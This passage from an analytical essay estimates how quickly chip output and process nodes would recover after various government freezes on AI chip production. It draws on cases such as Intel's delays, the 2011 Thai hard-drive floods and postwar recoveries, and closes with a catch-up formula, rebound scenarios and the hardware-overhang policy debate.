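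Some catch-up happens even in the last row, because a research effort at trend level would be working on problems that the industry would otherwise have solved years earlier with fewer people. But idle teams tend to lose researchers, so the industry would be unlikely to restart at trend level. If it restarted with its pre-freeze effort and increased that by the usual 7 percent a year, the four-year delay would never shrink.

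The table covers only research, so bringing a node into volume production would take additional time. It also assumes that progress is proportional to spending, but a second team can't shorten the three months a wafer spends in the fab. The data end in 2014, when transistor density was still rising faster than it is now. The 7 percent is a reasonable guide to how quickly the work gets harder, but it isn't much help in predicting the pace of future nodes.

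### Firms that stalled or skipped

No leading chipmaker has gone through a freeze, but several companies have fallen behind or tried to miss out a generation.

High-volume production on one node doesn't guarantee progress to the next. Intel's 10-nanometre process, roughly equal to TSMC's N7, was due around 2016 but reached high volume only in late 2019, even though Intel had plenty of money and was making large numbers of 14-nanometre chips throughout. Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single generation. EUV machines were not ready, so it had to make each of the finest patterns with several exposures.

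Intel then took about six years to get from 10-nanometre volume production to 18A, its first node with nanosheets and back-side power. It began using EUV in production with Intel 4 in 2023, after TSMC and Samsung had been running the machines for four years. In September 2024 it cancelled 20A, the node meant to introduce nanosheets, and moved straight to 18A, saying that the work on 20A had carried over. Skipping 20A is the closest thing to a test of whether a pilot line can replace a volume node.

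The result was mixed. 18A reached volume production in late 2025, at about the same time as N2, and gave Intel back-side power more than a year before TSMC, but its yield was poor for a long time. Intel said in September 2024 that 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre, at which about two-thirds of chips the size of a laptop processor would work. In August 2025 Reuters reported that only around 10 percent of the first laptop processors met Intel's specifications. Intel said yields were better than that but gave no number. Both figures could be roughly right, since a chip with no fatal defect can still be too slow or use too much power. In January 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yields were on plan but below where he wanted them.

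In August 2018 the American foundry GlobalFoundries halted work indefinitely, for lack of money, on a 7-nanometre process that was close to production. In 2017 its chief executive at the time had estimated that a 7-nanometre fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and a 5-nanometre fab $14 billion to $18 billion, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. AMD, its largest customer, moved its 7-nanometre work to TSMC. GlobalFoundries turned to specialised chips on older processes and has not returned to the leading edge.

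Few companies have ever returned to the leading edge. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometre generation and five at 22 and 20 nanometres. By 2023, three were left at the leading edge. If Samsung or Intel lost its leading-edge business in a freeze, the loss might therefore be permanent, even if TSMC recovered completely.

Rapidus is attempting the biggest jump. A group of Japanese companies founded it in August 2022, when the most advanced logic chips made in Japan were at about 40 nanometres, and it aims to make 2-nanometre chips in volume in 2027. It licensed the process from IBM, sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and opened a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025. By that July it had working nanosheet transistors, though it did not release a yield figure. Rapidus went from founding to a working device in less than three years,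 which suggests that a team can skip many nodes if another company supplies the process. It has not yet shown that it can make good chips in volume, and its planned five years to production are at the short end of what Wei says TSMC needs.

SMIC knows its targets as well as anyone but has trouble reaching them without EUV machines. It prints fine layers with several exposures on older machines, which adds steps and chances for error. Its 7-nanometre process appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, five years after TSMC began volume production of N7. A denser version followed in a phone in late 2025, five years after TSMC's N5, and analysts who took the chip apart judged it less dense than N5. SMIC's lag behind TSMC has stayed roughly constant. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on large AI processors was close to 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier.

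| Firm | Interruption or gap | Outcome | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 10 nm about three years late | 18A in volume in late 2025, yield still below target in January 2026 | EUV machines proven in rivals' fabs; TSMC made some of its processors |
| GlobalFoundries | Stopped 7 nm in 2018 | Never returned | Had licensed 14 nm from Samsung |
| Rapidus | Starts at 2 nm with no earlier node | Working transistors in 2025, volume planned for 2027 | IBM's process, ASML's machines |
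| SMIC | No EUV machines | About five years behind TSMC | Foreign equipment, staff who had worked at TSMC |

All of these firms could draw on a working industry. Intel bought machines that others had debugged, Rapidus received a process from IBM, and SMIC could hire people who had run the same node elsewhere. After a worldwide full freeze, firms would have only records and memories of processes that had once worked. An output-only freeze would preserve more, because laboratories and toolmakers would still be developing new processes, but no one would have experience running those processes in volume.

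### How much AI could speed up process development

AI tools could shorten the analysis and planning in process development. They can sort defect images, compare millions of sensor readings to find the machine that caused a fault, suggest which settings to try next, and plan how wafers move through the fab. Fabs already use simpler versions of these tools. The physical steps would take as long as before. A wafer would still spend weeks in the line, a reliability test would still run for 1,000 hours, and some faults in new machines would still appear only with use.

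Suppose, as a rough model, that one round of improvement takes 90 days for the wafers to go through the line and 30 days for engineers to test them, diagnose problems and plan the next trial. Nine rounds would take about three years. If AI cut the 30 days to five, nine rounds would take 2.3 years. If it also chose better experiments, so that six rounds were enough, they would take 1.6 years. Building capacity and raising output would take as long as before, so a six-year path from development to high volume would become 10 to 25 percent shorter.

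Real development is less sequential, because engineers start new wafers before the last ones finish and test some steps separately in days. An AI system that could accurately predict yield without running wafers would change the estimate far more, but it would have to foresee faults that no one has seen. AI also can't trace a fault if no sensor recorded its cause.

During an output-only freeze, AI could be especially useful, since engineers would have years of production data to analyse and fewer urgent problems. In a full freeze, they could still study old data but couldn't test any resulting ideas.

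Faster tools don't necessarily reduce the remaining delay, though, because the industry would also have had AI tools without a freeze, and those tools would have improved each year. If governments paused AI development alongside chipmaking, engineers would resume work with AI from the year the pause began. Without the pauses, both chips and the software used to develop them would have improved for several more years.

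## Whether interrupted technologies have returned to their old trend

A chip industry that repaired its fabs, rehired its engineers and built its missing plants might still grow no faster than before the freeze, and so never make up the lost years. There seems to be no case of governments lifting a worldwide, years-long ban on a fast-improving product. But floods, wars and shortages have interrupted other industries, and the figures for some of these interruptions are good enough to compare with the earlier trend.

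### The 2011 floods and hard-drive prices

Hard drives are one of the closer comparisons with chips. A few companies make them in a few large plants, and for decades the price per gigabyte fell quickly and fairly steadily, a pattern engineers call Kryder's law. In October 2011, floods in Thailand stopped plants with about a quarter of the world's production capacity, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. Other estimates run as high as 40 percent.

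The industry shipped 175.2 million drives in the third quarter of 2011, according to the trade magazine TWICE. It shipped 123.3 million in the fourth, a drop of 30 percent. Semiconductor Digest (2012) reported that Western Digital's shipments halved, while those of Seagate, whose Thai plant stayed dry, fell only 8 percent. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December and others the following March. In February 2012 the research firm IHS iSuppli forecast that shipments would pass their pre-flood level in the third quarter, according to StorageNewsletter (2012). That forecast was about right, as CRN's *IHS iSuppli* (2012) reported that manufacturers had fully recovered their capacity by late September, partly by building new plants in other countries. Output therefore took about 11 months to regain its old level.

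Hard drive prices took longer to recover. The average price rose from $51 to $66 within a quarter, and IHS did not expect it to return to its old level until 2014, according to *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012). The trade magazine CIE reported that manufacturers had to pay for moving production and for more expensive components, and that computer makers had signed annual contracts at the higher prices.

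The online backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, reported in *Farming Hard Drives* (2013) that it paid 4.4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011. Two months later, the 3-terabyte drive it usually bought had risen from about $130 to $249. Backblaze kept its cost below 6.5 cents a gigabyte by switching brands and taking drives out of external cases, but it didn't pay 4.4 cents again until September 2013. Industry pundits had predicted a recovery within three months to a year. Backblaze spent $2.31 million on drives over the two years and estimated that it would have spent $1.78 million if prices had kept falling at their earlier rate.

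In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen used the floods to look for catch-up growth. Research had presumably continued while the plants were under water, so one might expect prices to fall unusually fast once production resumed. In August 2012 a 3-terabyte drive cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. Gwern assumed there would be no catch-up and that the price would halve every year from then on.

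A forecast that halves the price of a gigabyte every year is too steep. The price had fallen about 35 percent a year from 2003 to 2010, according to Byrne (2015), in *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation*, a US Federal Reserve note. The table adds a forecast at that rate, starting from the same price. All figures are in gigabytes per dollar.

| Date | Gwern's forecast | Forecast at 35% a year | Actual |
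|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 26 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 31 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 40 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 47 | 33 |

Drive prices never met even the less demanding forecast. They fell about 22 percent a year, although they started from a level that the shortage had inflated. Gwern concluded that no catch-up had occurred and that chip fabs were unlikely to be much more robust.

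### Why the old trend did not return

The floods may have had little to do with the long slowdown, because drives were already becoming harder to improve. Areal density, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk, grew 30 percent a year from 2003 to 2010 and about 10 percent a year from then to 2014, according to Byrne. If a disk costs the same however much it holds, density growth of 30 percent cuts the cost of a gigabyte by 23 percent a year, and growth of 10 percent cuts it by 9 percent. That difference accounts for more than half of the slowdown in price declines. Prices fell only 13 percent a year from 2010 to 2014.

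The timing also suggests that the floods did not cause the slowdown. Byrne's price index for large storage systems fell 30 percent in 2009 but only 18 percent in 2010, a year before the floods, and about 20 percent in each of the two years after them. David Rosenthal, who models the cost of storing data for decades, also dated the slowdown to 2010. In *Patting Myself On The Back* (2017), a post on DSHR's Blog, he recalled estimating in 2014 that storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. He had projected that prices would fall 10 to 20 percent a year from there, and Backblaze's costs stayed within that range up to 2017.

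How far behind drives are therefore depends on which trend they would have followed without the floods. The table compares what Backblaze paid with two hypothetical price trends, both starting from 4.4 cents in September 2011. In one, prices keep falling 26 percent a year, as Backblaze's did from January 2009 to January 2011. In the other, they fall 9 percent a year, in line with the slower growth in density. The 2022 price comes from Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

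| Date | Price per gigabyte | Delay if prices would have fallen 26% a year | Delay if prices would have fallen 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 4.4 cents | 2 years | 2 years |
| Mid-2017 | About 3 cents | 4.5 years | 1.8 years |
| November 2022 | 1.4 cents | 7.4 years | None |

The slower trend is more believable because density growth had slowed. By that trend, the floods set drives back about two years, which they made up over the following nine years, mostly after 2017. The 9 percent rate is based on density data that end in 2014, so the return to trend by 2022 is approximate.

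Gwern suggested another cause, that the industry had shrunk to three manufacturers with less reason to undercut each other. Seagate had agreed to buy Samsung's drive business, and Western Digital to buy Hitachi's, months before the floods. IHS thought the mergers would hold prices up for a few quarters. The mergers' effect on innovation is less clear. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) found that Seagate afterwards spent more on research, patented more and launched more products, and that its new drives cost less per gigabyte. Results for Western Digital were mixed, but China's competition regulator had made it run Hitachi's business separately for two years, with duplicate production and sales teams.

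*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) modelled the same industry and found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation. An earlier version of the study concluded that regulators should block mergers once six or fewer manufacturers remain, which implies that going from five to three did some harm. But the mergers can't explain a slowdown that began in 2010.

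Demand also weakened, at least in the number of drives sold. Shipments peaked at 651 million in 2010 and fell to 259 million in 2021, according to StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Perfectly Flat Y/Y in 2021 at 259 Million Units* (2022). In April 2012 the research firm IDC had instead predicted growth of 9.6 percent a year until 2016, according to eWeek. But people were buying fewer desktop computers, and portable devices used flash memory rather than hard drives. High drive prices after the floods may have led some buyers to switch to flash sooner, though we can't tell how many from the shipment figures.

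Manufacturers were not short of money. Their revenue reached a record of about $37 billion in 2012, probably because of the high prices, according to TechSpot's *HDD revenue retrospect*. They apparently had few better drives ready to manufacture, and yearly declines in demand gave them little reason to expand. But the total capacity they shipped kept growing, reaching a record 1.3 zettabytes (1.3 trillion gigabytes) in 2021.

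Gwern was therefore right that prices didn't quickly return to the old trend, but the floods are a poor explanation for most of the gap. Similarly, if the AI boom would have slowed anyway, people could wrongly blame a chip freeze for the slowdown.

### Heninger's search for overhang

A single industry isn't enough to tell how often technologies catch up. In December 2023, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for more cases in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and answered "No." He was studying hardware overhang, the possible jump after a pause in AI training.

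To count as a case of overhang, a technology had to meet three conditions. Something external, such as a law or a war, had to pause it; an important input, such as engines for cars, had to keep improving during the pause; and the technology then had to grow faster than before because of the better input. Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections for a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return, and then checked the cause. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most giving a product's cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress has 21 cases, mostly of record performance. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

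The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, did not resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Jet engines had improved in the meantime because air forces, and later airlines, wanted them. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the pre-war trend. Few people spent much on the record, so the long wait partly reflects a lack of interest. A chip industry with paying customers would presumably put improved inputs to use sooner.

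Optical fibre returned to its trend after a pause, but Heninger excluded it because nothing external had caused the pause. The next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, and capacity jumped when engineers had all three. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, met his condition of a full ban that was later reversed, but he found no usable data on production costs. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper.

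Heninger suggested some reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Investors and students also move to other fields during a ban, and money returns faster than people do. Finally, an input may stop improving if the banned technology was one of its main uses. Advanced chips depend heavily on demand from AI, unlike jet engines, which didn't depend on racing cars.

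Some commenters thought his examples were overhangs that he had ruled out on technicalities. One argued that growth should look much the same after a regulation is lifted as after a technical problem is solved. That is partly right, since fibre shows that several delayed improvements can arrive together. But engineers worked on fibre throughout its pause, and a ban on research would prevent such work.

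Another reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example, since they limited warships while aircraft kept improving. By this reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, American aircraft-carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger then looked at the tonnage of several navies and found something like overhang in the American data and perhaps the Italian, but not in any other great power's. A naval writer persuaded him that the data were unreliable, and argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Wartime spending paid for the growth, though the treaties may have left room for it.

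Heninger asked what happens when governments pause a technology while its main input keeps improving. Chips are that input in a pause on AI training, but a full hardware freeze would stop chip progress too. His survey is most relevant to a freeze on output alone, which could end with newer nodes ready for production. It provides little evidence about a full freeze, or about how fast companies can rebuild lost output, which takes construction more than invention.

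### Recoveries after war and shortage

Some industries have recovered strongly when customers were waiting. In February 1942 the American government stopped civilian car production so that factories could make weapons, and it let production resume in mid-1945. Factories built about 3.8 million cars in 1941, 2.1 million in 1946, 3.6 million in 1947 and 3.9 million in 1948. Output therefore took about three years to regain its old level, even though the companies had kept their plants and much of their workforce busy. By 1950 output had reached 6.7 million, because families had waited years to replace their cars.

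The Depression had cut car output by about three-quarters, so there was no steady prewar trend to measure its recovery against. Designs took longer to recover than output. Most 1946 models were 1942 cars with small changes, and the big manufacturers' new designs mostly arrived in 1948 and 1949. A chip industry leaving a full freeze would probably also start by making its old products.

Japan's economy returned to its pre-war trend and then passed it. According to the historian Angus Maddison's estimates, output per person had grown about 2 percent a year in the 50 years before 1940. It fell by half between 1940 and 1945 and regained its 1940 level around 1956. It reached the level projected from the pre-war trend in the early 1960s, about 16 years after the war, and was about 80 percent above the trend by 1970. Japanese companies could buy machines and license methods that American companies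 had kept developing. A worldwide freeze would rule out that kind of help.

Memory chips may be an example of recovery within the chip industry. *Slowing Moore's Law* points to a plateau in memory prices from about 1993 to 1997, which began around the time of the epoxy fire. High prices had encouraged manufacturers to build new fabs, and when these opened, the price of a standard memory chip fell by more than 70 percent in 1996 alone. That seems to have brought prices roughly back to their earlier path. The plateau had more to do with strong demand than with lost production, so the case is better evidence of how overbuilding can end a shortage than of how the industry would recover from a halt.

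### How much the cases can support

Industries usually regained their old output if their plants and customers survived, though this took anywhere from 11 months for hard drives to three years for American cars. They returned to their old trend less often. Where growth sped up afterwards, either people elsewhere had kept improving something useful, as with jet engines and American industrial methods, or buyers had a backlog of demand. An output-only freeze could create both conditions if AI companies still wanted chips, while a full freeze would create only the backlog.

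Growth at the old rate or slower is therefore a better first guess than rapid catch-up, and Heninger reaches the same view about AI. The guess is weak because so few cases exist. Heninger doesn't report how many of his several hundred graphs contained a pause with an external cause. If there were only five and none recovered, the chance of recovery could still be as high as 45 percent, because at that rate five pauses in a row would end without recovery about one time in 20. The Japanese and American recoveries are no better as a sample, because they are well known partly for being so strong.

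The result can also depend on the choice of trend. Hard drives, for example, were either 7.4 years late in 2022 or not late at all, depending on the trend used. None of these cases involved every company in the world stopping both production and research at the same time, then restarting together.

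## Estimating the rebound for freezes of different kinds and lengths

A short formula can estimate the length of the rebound by combining the restart of the old factories with the catch-up growth that follows. The result depends strongly on a few growth rates.

### The catch-up formula

Let output equal 1 on the day the freeze begins. Without a freeze, output would grow by a factor of $G$ each year, reaching $G^t$ after $t$ years. The freeze lasts $T$ years. Factories then need $R$ more years to get back to an output of 1, after which output grows by a factor of $H$ each year.

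After $x$ years of that growth, output is $H^x$. By then $T + R + x$ years have passed since the freeze began, so the trend has reached $G^{T+R+x}$. Output is back on trend when the two are equal:

$$H^x = G^{T+R+x}$$

Taking logarithms gives $x \ln H = (T + R + x) \ln G$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{T + R}{\dfrac{\ln H}{\ln G} - 1}$$

Suppose a freeze lasts three years, factories need another year to regain their old output, and output would otherwise have doubled every year. If output then grows 2.5-fold a year, it returns to trend after about 12 more years, or about 13 years after the freeze ends. If it grows fourfold a year, it returns to trend after 4 more years, or 5 years after the freeze ends. If growth after the restart ($H$) is no greater than trend growth ($G$), output never returns to trend.

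The numerator is the delay remaining on the day factories regain their old output, and the denominator is the years of delay the industry removes per calendar year. With 2.5-fold annual growth against a trend of annual doubling, the industry removes about four months of delay a year.

The table keeps the three-year freeze and one-year restart but uses growth rates closer to what a chip industry could sustain. It shows how many years output would take to get from its pre-freeze level back to trend.

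| Growth without a freeze | 30% a year afterwards | 50% a year afterwards | 100% a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 30% a year | Never | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 60% a year | Never | Never | 8.4 |

The formula assumes that growth after the restart stays at $H$ until the industry has caught up. Fast growth may not last that long. If it lasts $s$ years and then falls back to the trend rate, part of the delay is permanent:

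$$D = (T + R) - s\left(\frac{\ln H}{\ln G} - 1\right)$$

If the trend is 30 percent growth a year and the industry grows 50 percent a year for four years, it would make up 2.2 years of a four-year delay and stay 1.8 years behind. The formula also leaves out any effect of the freeze's length on $H$, although a longer freeze would weaken the toolmakers that growth depends on.

### Which growth rates to use

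CNAS estimates that AI computing power grows more than threefold a year. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips doubled every 10 months, or grew 2.3-fold a year.

An industry could hardly grow faster than trends like these. If it made 50 percent more chips each year and each chip improved 1.6-fold, computing power would grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate it would never catch up with a 2.5-fold trend, and it would need almost 80 years to make up a four-year delay if the trend were 2.3-fold.

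Designers could shorten the initial delay in computing power by preparing better chips during an output-only freeze. If chips improved 1.6-fold a year through a three-year freeze and a one-year restart, each would be 6.6 times as powerful as before. That equals two years of growth at the trend of 2.5-fold a year, so the delay would start at two years instead of four. This estimate is generous, because some of the recent improvement came from using more silicon per chip.

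The scenarios below count chips and assume 50 percent annual growth after the restart, the top of the 30 to 50 percent range that the supply of new tools would probably allow. Fab construction time also limits growth. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a sample of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years as typical, though it may count from an earlier starting point.

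Spending more can shorten these times, but the cost rises steeply. *GATE* assumes that the extra cost of rapid expansion rises with the square of the pace for ordinary capital, but with the third to fifth power for AI computing. Doubling the pace would then multiply the extra cost by 8 to 32 instead of 4. Those exponents are based on the modellers' judgement about a complicated supply chain, not on data from past expansions.

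A shortage of skilled people may be an even firmer limit. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that this shortage makes it unlikely that chip factories alone could support more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing by 2034, though they still consider a large expansion plausible. Their analysis concerns an industry that keeps running, and a freeze that scattered engineers would make the shortage worse.

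The trend without a freeze is the least certain input. The scenarios assume that growth in the number of chips would have slowed from 60 percent a year to between 15 and 30 percent, because AI companies were running out of wafers to take from phone makers. If growth had stayed at 60 percent, output would never return to trend in any scenario.

### Nine scenarios

The table gives estimates of how many years after a freeze ends it would take for AI chip output to regain its old level, for output to return to trend, and for the newest nodes in volume production to be as advanced as they would have been without the freeze. "Inferred" means the range comes from calculations on data about similar situations. "Guessed" means judgement supplies at least one important input. No entry is measured, because no government has tried such a freeze, but some of the inputs are, such as recent growth rates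 and the recovery of Renesas' Naka factory.

| Freeze | Old output | Output trend | Node trend | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only, 2 years | ½ to 1½ (inferred) | 2 to 8 (inferred) | 1 to 3 (inferred) | Building the missing fabs |
| Output-only, 5 years | 1 to 2½ (inferred) | 4 to 16 (guessed) | 1 to 5 (guessed) | New EUV machines |
| Output-only, 10 years | 1½ to 4 (guessed) | 8 to 30 (guessed) | 1 to 7 (guessed) | New EUV machines |
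| Full, 2 years | 1 to 2 (inferred) | 3 to 9 (guessed) | 3 to 6 (guessed) | Restarting the toolmakers |
| Full, 5 years | 2 to 4 (guessed) | 6 to 20 (guessed) | 5 to 9 (guessed) | Optics and parts with only one maker |
| Full, 10 years | 3 to 8 (guessed) | 10 to 40 (guessed) | 7 to 11 (guessed) | Retraining engineers |
| Dismantling, 2 years | 10 to 15 (guessed) | 16 or more (guessed) | 11 or more (guessed) | Rebuilding the optics plants |
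| Dismantling, 5 years | 10 to 18 (guessed) | 18 or more (guessed) | 12 or more (guessed) | Rebuilding the optics plants |
| Dismantling, 10 years | 12 to 20 (guessed) | 24 or more (guessed) | 13 or more (guessed) | Finding people who can make the optics |

The fast end of each output-only range assumes the freeze covers only AI chips, so AI companies would only have to win back wafers and restart HBM and packaging lines. The slow end assumes governments stop all leading-edge volume production. In the full freezes, returning to the old output level also depends on suppliers and retraining, which could take nearly two years after a five-year halt.

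The output trend column comes from the formula. The fast end assumes 15 percent trend growth and the shortest restart, and the slow end assumes 30 percent and the longest. Figures above about 15 years are more calculations than forecasts, since nobody can know whether chip output would have grown steadily for that long. Trend growth affects these results more than the damage from the freeze does. For example, after a five-year full freeze with a two-year restart, catching up would take 6 years in total with 15 percent trend growth and 15 years with 30 percent.

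For nodes, the table uses the earlier assumption that each year's worth of progress takes 7 percent more research than the one before. The fast end of the output-only ranges assumes fully funded research and a year to reach volume production. The slow end assumes companies cut research to half its trend level during the freeze and then raise it to one and a half times the trend level.

In the full freezes, pilot lines take a year to restart, and research then runs at one and a half to two times its trend level. That research rate is optimistic, because companies would need enough experienced researchers as well as the money. If research only returned to its trend level, the node delay left by a five-year full freeze would take eight to nine years to halve and would never disappear completely.

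After dismantling, a rebuilt supply chain might need five to eight years to deliver its first EUV machine. Suppose the industry had lost 300 machines and could replace them with 200 of the faster current model. If ASML delivered 10 in the first year and increased deliveries by 50 percent a year, it would need almost six years to supply all 200. The last machines would take another year to contribute finished chips, so total output would return to its old level after 12 to 15 years. AI chip output could recover somewhat earlier if AI companies outbid everyone else for the first wafers.

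In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* post, the reader who proposed dismantling expected that rebuilding the chain and training cutting-edge AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years. The reader published no calculation, but the range is close to the one here. A second reader pointed to China's effort to build its own EUV machine, which they said began around 2019. Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in 2025 and that China's government wants working chips from it by 2028. Meeting that target would mean the first chips took nine years, with state funding, experienced staff and some access to existing suppliers. But China had to work against export controls, which a worldwide industry rebuilding with every government's permission would not face.

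### Demand when the freeze ends

The model assumes that customers want every chip the industry can make. That would probably be true if AI companies kept their products and ambitions through the freeze. CNAS reports that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although much better chips had come out. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for the company's advanced chips was about three times what it could produce. A freeze during such a boom would leave a long queue of buyers and push prices up further.

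High prices would speed up rebuilding, because fabs are cheap compared with what people pay for the chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the economics of AI data centres, argues that Nvidia could afford to subsidise entire new fabs but probably won't do so directly. Money would do less to relieve a shortage of EUV mirrors, which take months to make.

Fear of another freeze would also deter this investment. Suppose a fab is expected to earn steady profits for ten years and investors want a 10 percent annual return. Each dollar of annual profit is worth $6.14 today. If investors also think there is a 10 percent chance each year that governments will stop production for good, each dollar of annual profit is worth $3.90. The fab would need 58 percent more profit each year to justify the same investment. A promise of compensation would help only if investors believed it, and a government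 that had just imposed one freeze might struggle to convince them.

AI companies could also lose manufacturing capacity to other customers during a freeze. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers, and the shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021, according to CNAS. If phone makers signed long contracts for the freed wafers during an AI-chip freeze, AI companies would have to wait until the contracts ended or pay the phone makers to give up the wafers.

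Demand might be weak instead, even if no limits on AI training outlasted the hardware freeze. AI companies would have spent years with less new computing power to sell. AI Impacts describes feedback loops in which better AI systems bring in revenue, investment and talent, which support further progress. A freeze would interrupt those loops, and they would take time to rebuild.

A Fortune commentary (2025) warned that if AI stops growing, the whole chip sector may be in jeopardy. The warning seems too strong for TSMC, which could survive on sales of phone and car chips for a long time, but it may well apply to a smaller foundry that had borrowed to expand.

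### The hardware overhang debate

Some opponents of pausing AI training argue that the resulting hardware overhang would make the eventual restart more dangerous.

In one online exchange, a critic of pausing estimated the combined effect of better hardware, better algorithms and more spending over a three-year pause. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card runs AI models about four times as well as its predecessor, the 3090. Three more generations with gains of that size would make hardware 64 times better for the same money. The critic assumed that algorithms would improve at least as much, which raises the factor to 4,096, and that spending would rise eightfold, which raises it to about 32,000.

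This overstates the hardware gain. Nvidia released the two cards about two years apart, so three years would bring one and a half generations, or an eightfold gain. If algorithms improved at the same rate, the total gain would be about 500-fold. That is still a very large jump, but most of it comes from better algorithms and bigger budgets, which a hardware freeze would affect only indirectly.

The other side of the exchange replied that chip progress depends on demand from the laboratories. Chipmakers had invested so cautiously that there was a shortage during a boom, so they would presumably invest even less if their biggest customers stopped buying. The critic thought the shortage might reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build fabs, and also expected demand to continue from gamers and people using existing AI models.

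Both sides have some support from the industry's record. Memory makers cut investment when sales fell in 2023, but use of existing models could sustain a lot of demand for chips without any new training. *Measured from the feed* (2026) models a mass-adoption scenario in which the volume of AI-generated video grows 60-fold between 2026 and 2030, and the number of processors grows with it. The scenario is not a prediction and leaves out limits on chip supply, but it shows that a pause confined to training could leave chipmakers with customers and a reason to keep improving their products.

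A hardware freeze is one way to prevent an overhang, but the chips already in use would limit how well a short freeze worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that major AI companies can keep increasing their computing power for a while by taking a larger share of the existing stock. Existing chips would also keep running for several years after production stopped. Suppose each chip works for five years, as the reader who proposed dismantling assumed, and computing power sold had been growing 2.5-fold a year. Most of the computing power would then be in chips less than a year old when production stopped completely, so about 60 percent would still be running four years later, and the rest would go in the fifth year.

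A cap on chip output would limit computing power less than a halt in production would. If governments held output at its level on the day the cap began and chips lasted five years, the total computing power in use would triple within five years, because each year's production would replace a much smaller batch from before the boom. If output instead grew 10 percent a year, the total would quadruple.

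The main objection to Plan S, the *AI 2040* shutdown that lets fabs keep expanding slowly, is that it leaves out hardware bans. A reader who raised this in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted governments to stop making lithography machines, retire existing ones over several years and buy back AI chips, so that computing power would shrink as hardware wore out. The reader conceded that this would be politically much harder than stopping AI alone, since it would affect all computers. A commenter replied that the proposal was promising but that its effectiveness depended heavily on how easily the supply chain could be rebuilt.

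*AI 2040* says the main downside of Plan S is that the agreement would probably break down. If a country left the agreement while its fabs were running under a cap, it could add to its computing power immediately. If the fabs had stood idle for five years, it would need two to four years to regain its old output. If governments had dismantled the chain, it would need ten years or more, and other countries could use that time to renew the agreement or intervene.

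A slow rebound is therefore more valuable when the agreement is more likely to collapse. Another participant in the discussion guessed that heavy restrictions on computing power might in many cases gain 15 to 30 years, even if no one tried to stop progress in algorithms.

The AI Futures Project's main concern about dismantling was secret projects. An author wrote that 100,000 hidden AI chips would give little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might be decisive in a world that had given up its own. The reader answered that the hidden chips would wear out in about five years with no replacements, and that spies would probably find the project. The speed of rebuilding matters here too, because countries without a chip supply chain could not make more chips to catch up with a secret project they discovered, and would have to rely on force or sanctions.

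Forethought, by contrast, worries about the growth in computing power under Plan A. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times more computing power makes runaway AI self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, if computing power were four years behind a trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, the runaway would be about 13 times slower. Forethought's alternative is to ban new computing power and fab construction and let AI improve slowly through software.

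Forethought argues that this keeps more options open. Governments could add hardware later if software progress proved unsafe, but they would struggle to destroy data centres and fabs once companies had built them. Forethought concedes that adding hardware would take a while. A slow rebound weakens the argument a little, since new fabs would take two to five years to build and the missing capacity much longer to replace. But it also makes the pause more stable, so the argument probably holds unless governments expect to need the extra hardware at short notice.

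Plan A relies instead on the threat that if one country breaks the agreement, its rival will destroy its data centres. Forethought points out that the rival would have to destroy the fabs too, because otherwise the cheating country could quickly replace its chips. In the earlier example of 2.5-fold growth, all the computing power in use equals about 20 months of production at the latest year's rate, so intact fabs could replace it in that time without expanding. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out a threat that wrecked so much of the economy.

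### What the designers of a freeze could change

Governments can't know in advance whether a freeze will end by agreement or by collapse. They may want chips back quickly if it ends by agreement because AI has become safer, but they will want a slow rebound if it ends because a country has broken out. A warm fab would restart quickly in either case, so planners have to decide which ending worries them more.

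| Part of the industry | To speed the rebound | To slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle fabs | Pay owners to keep them warm | Require a cold shutdown |
| Engineers | Pay teams to stay, and let them run some wafers | Let teams disperse |
| Process research | Keep pilot lines running | Close them |
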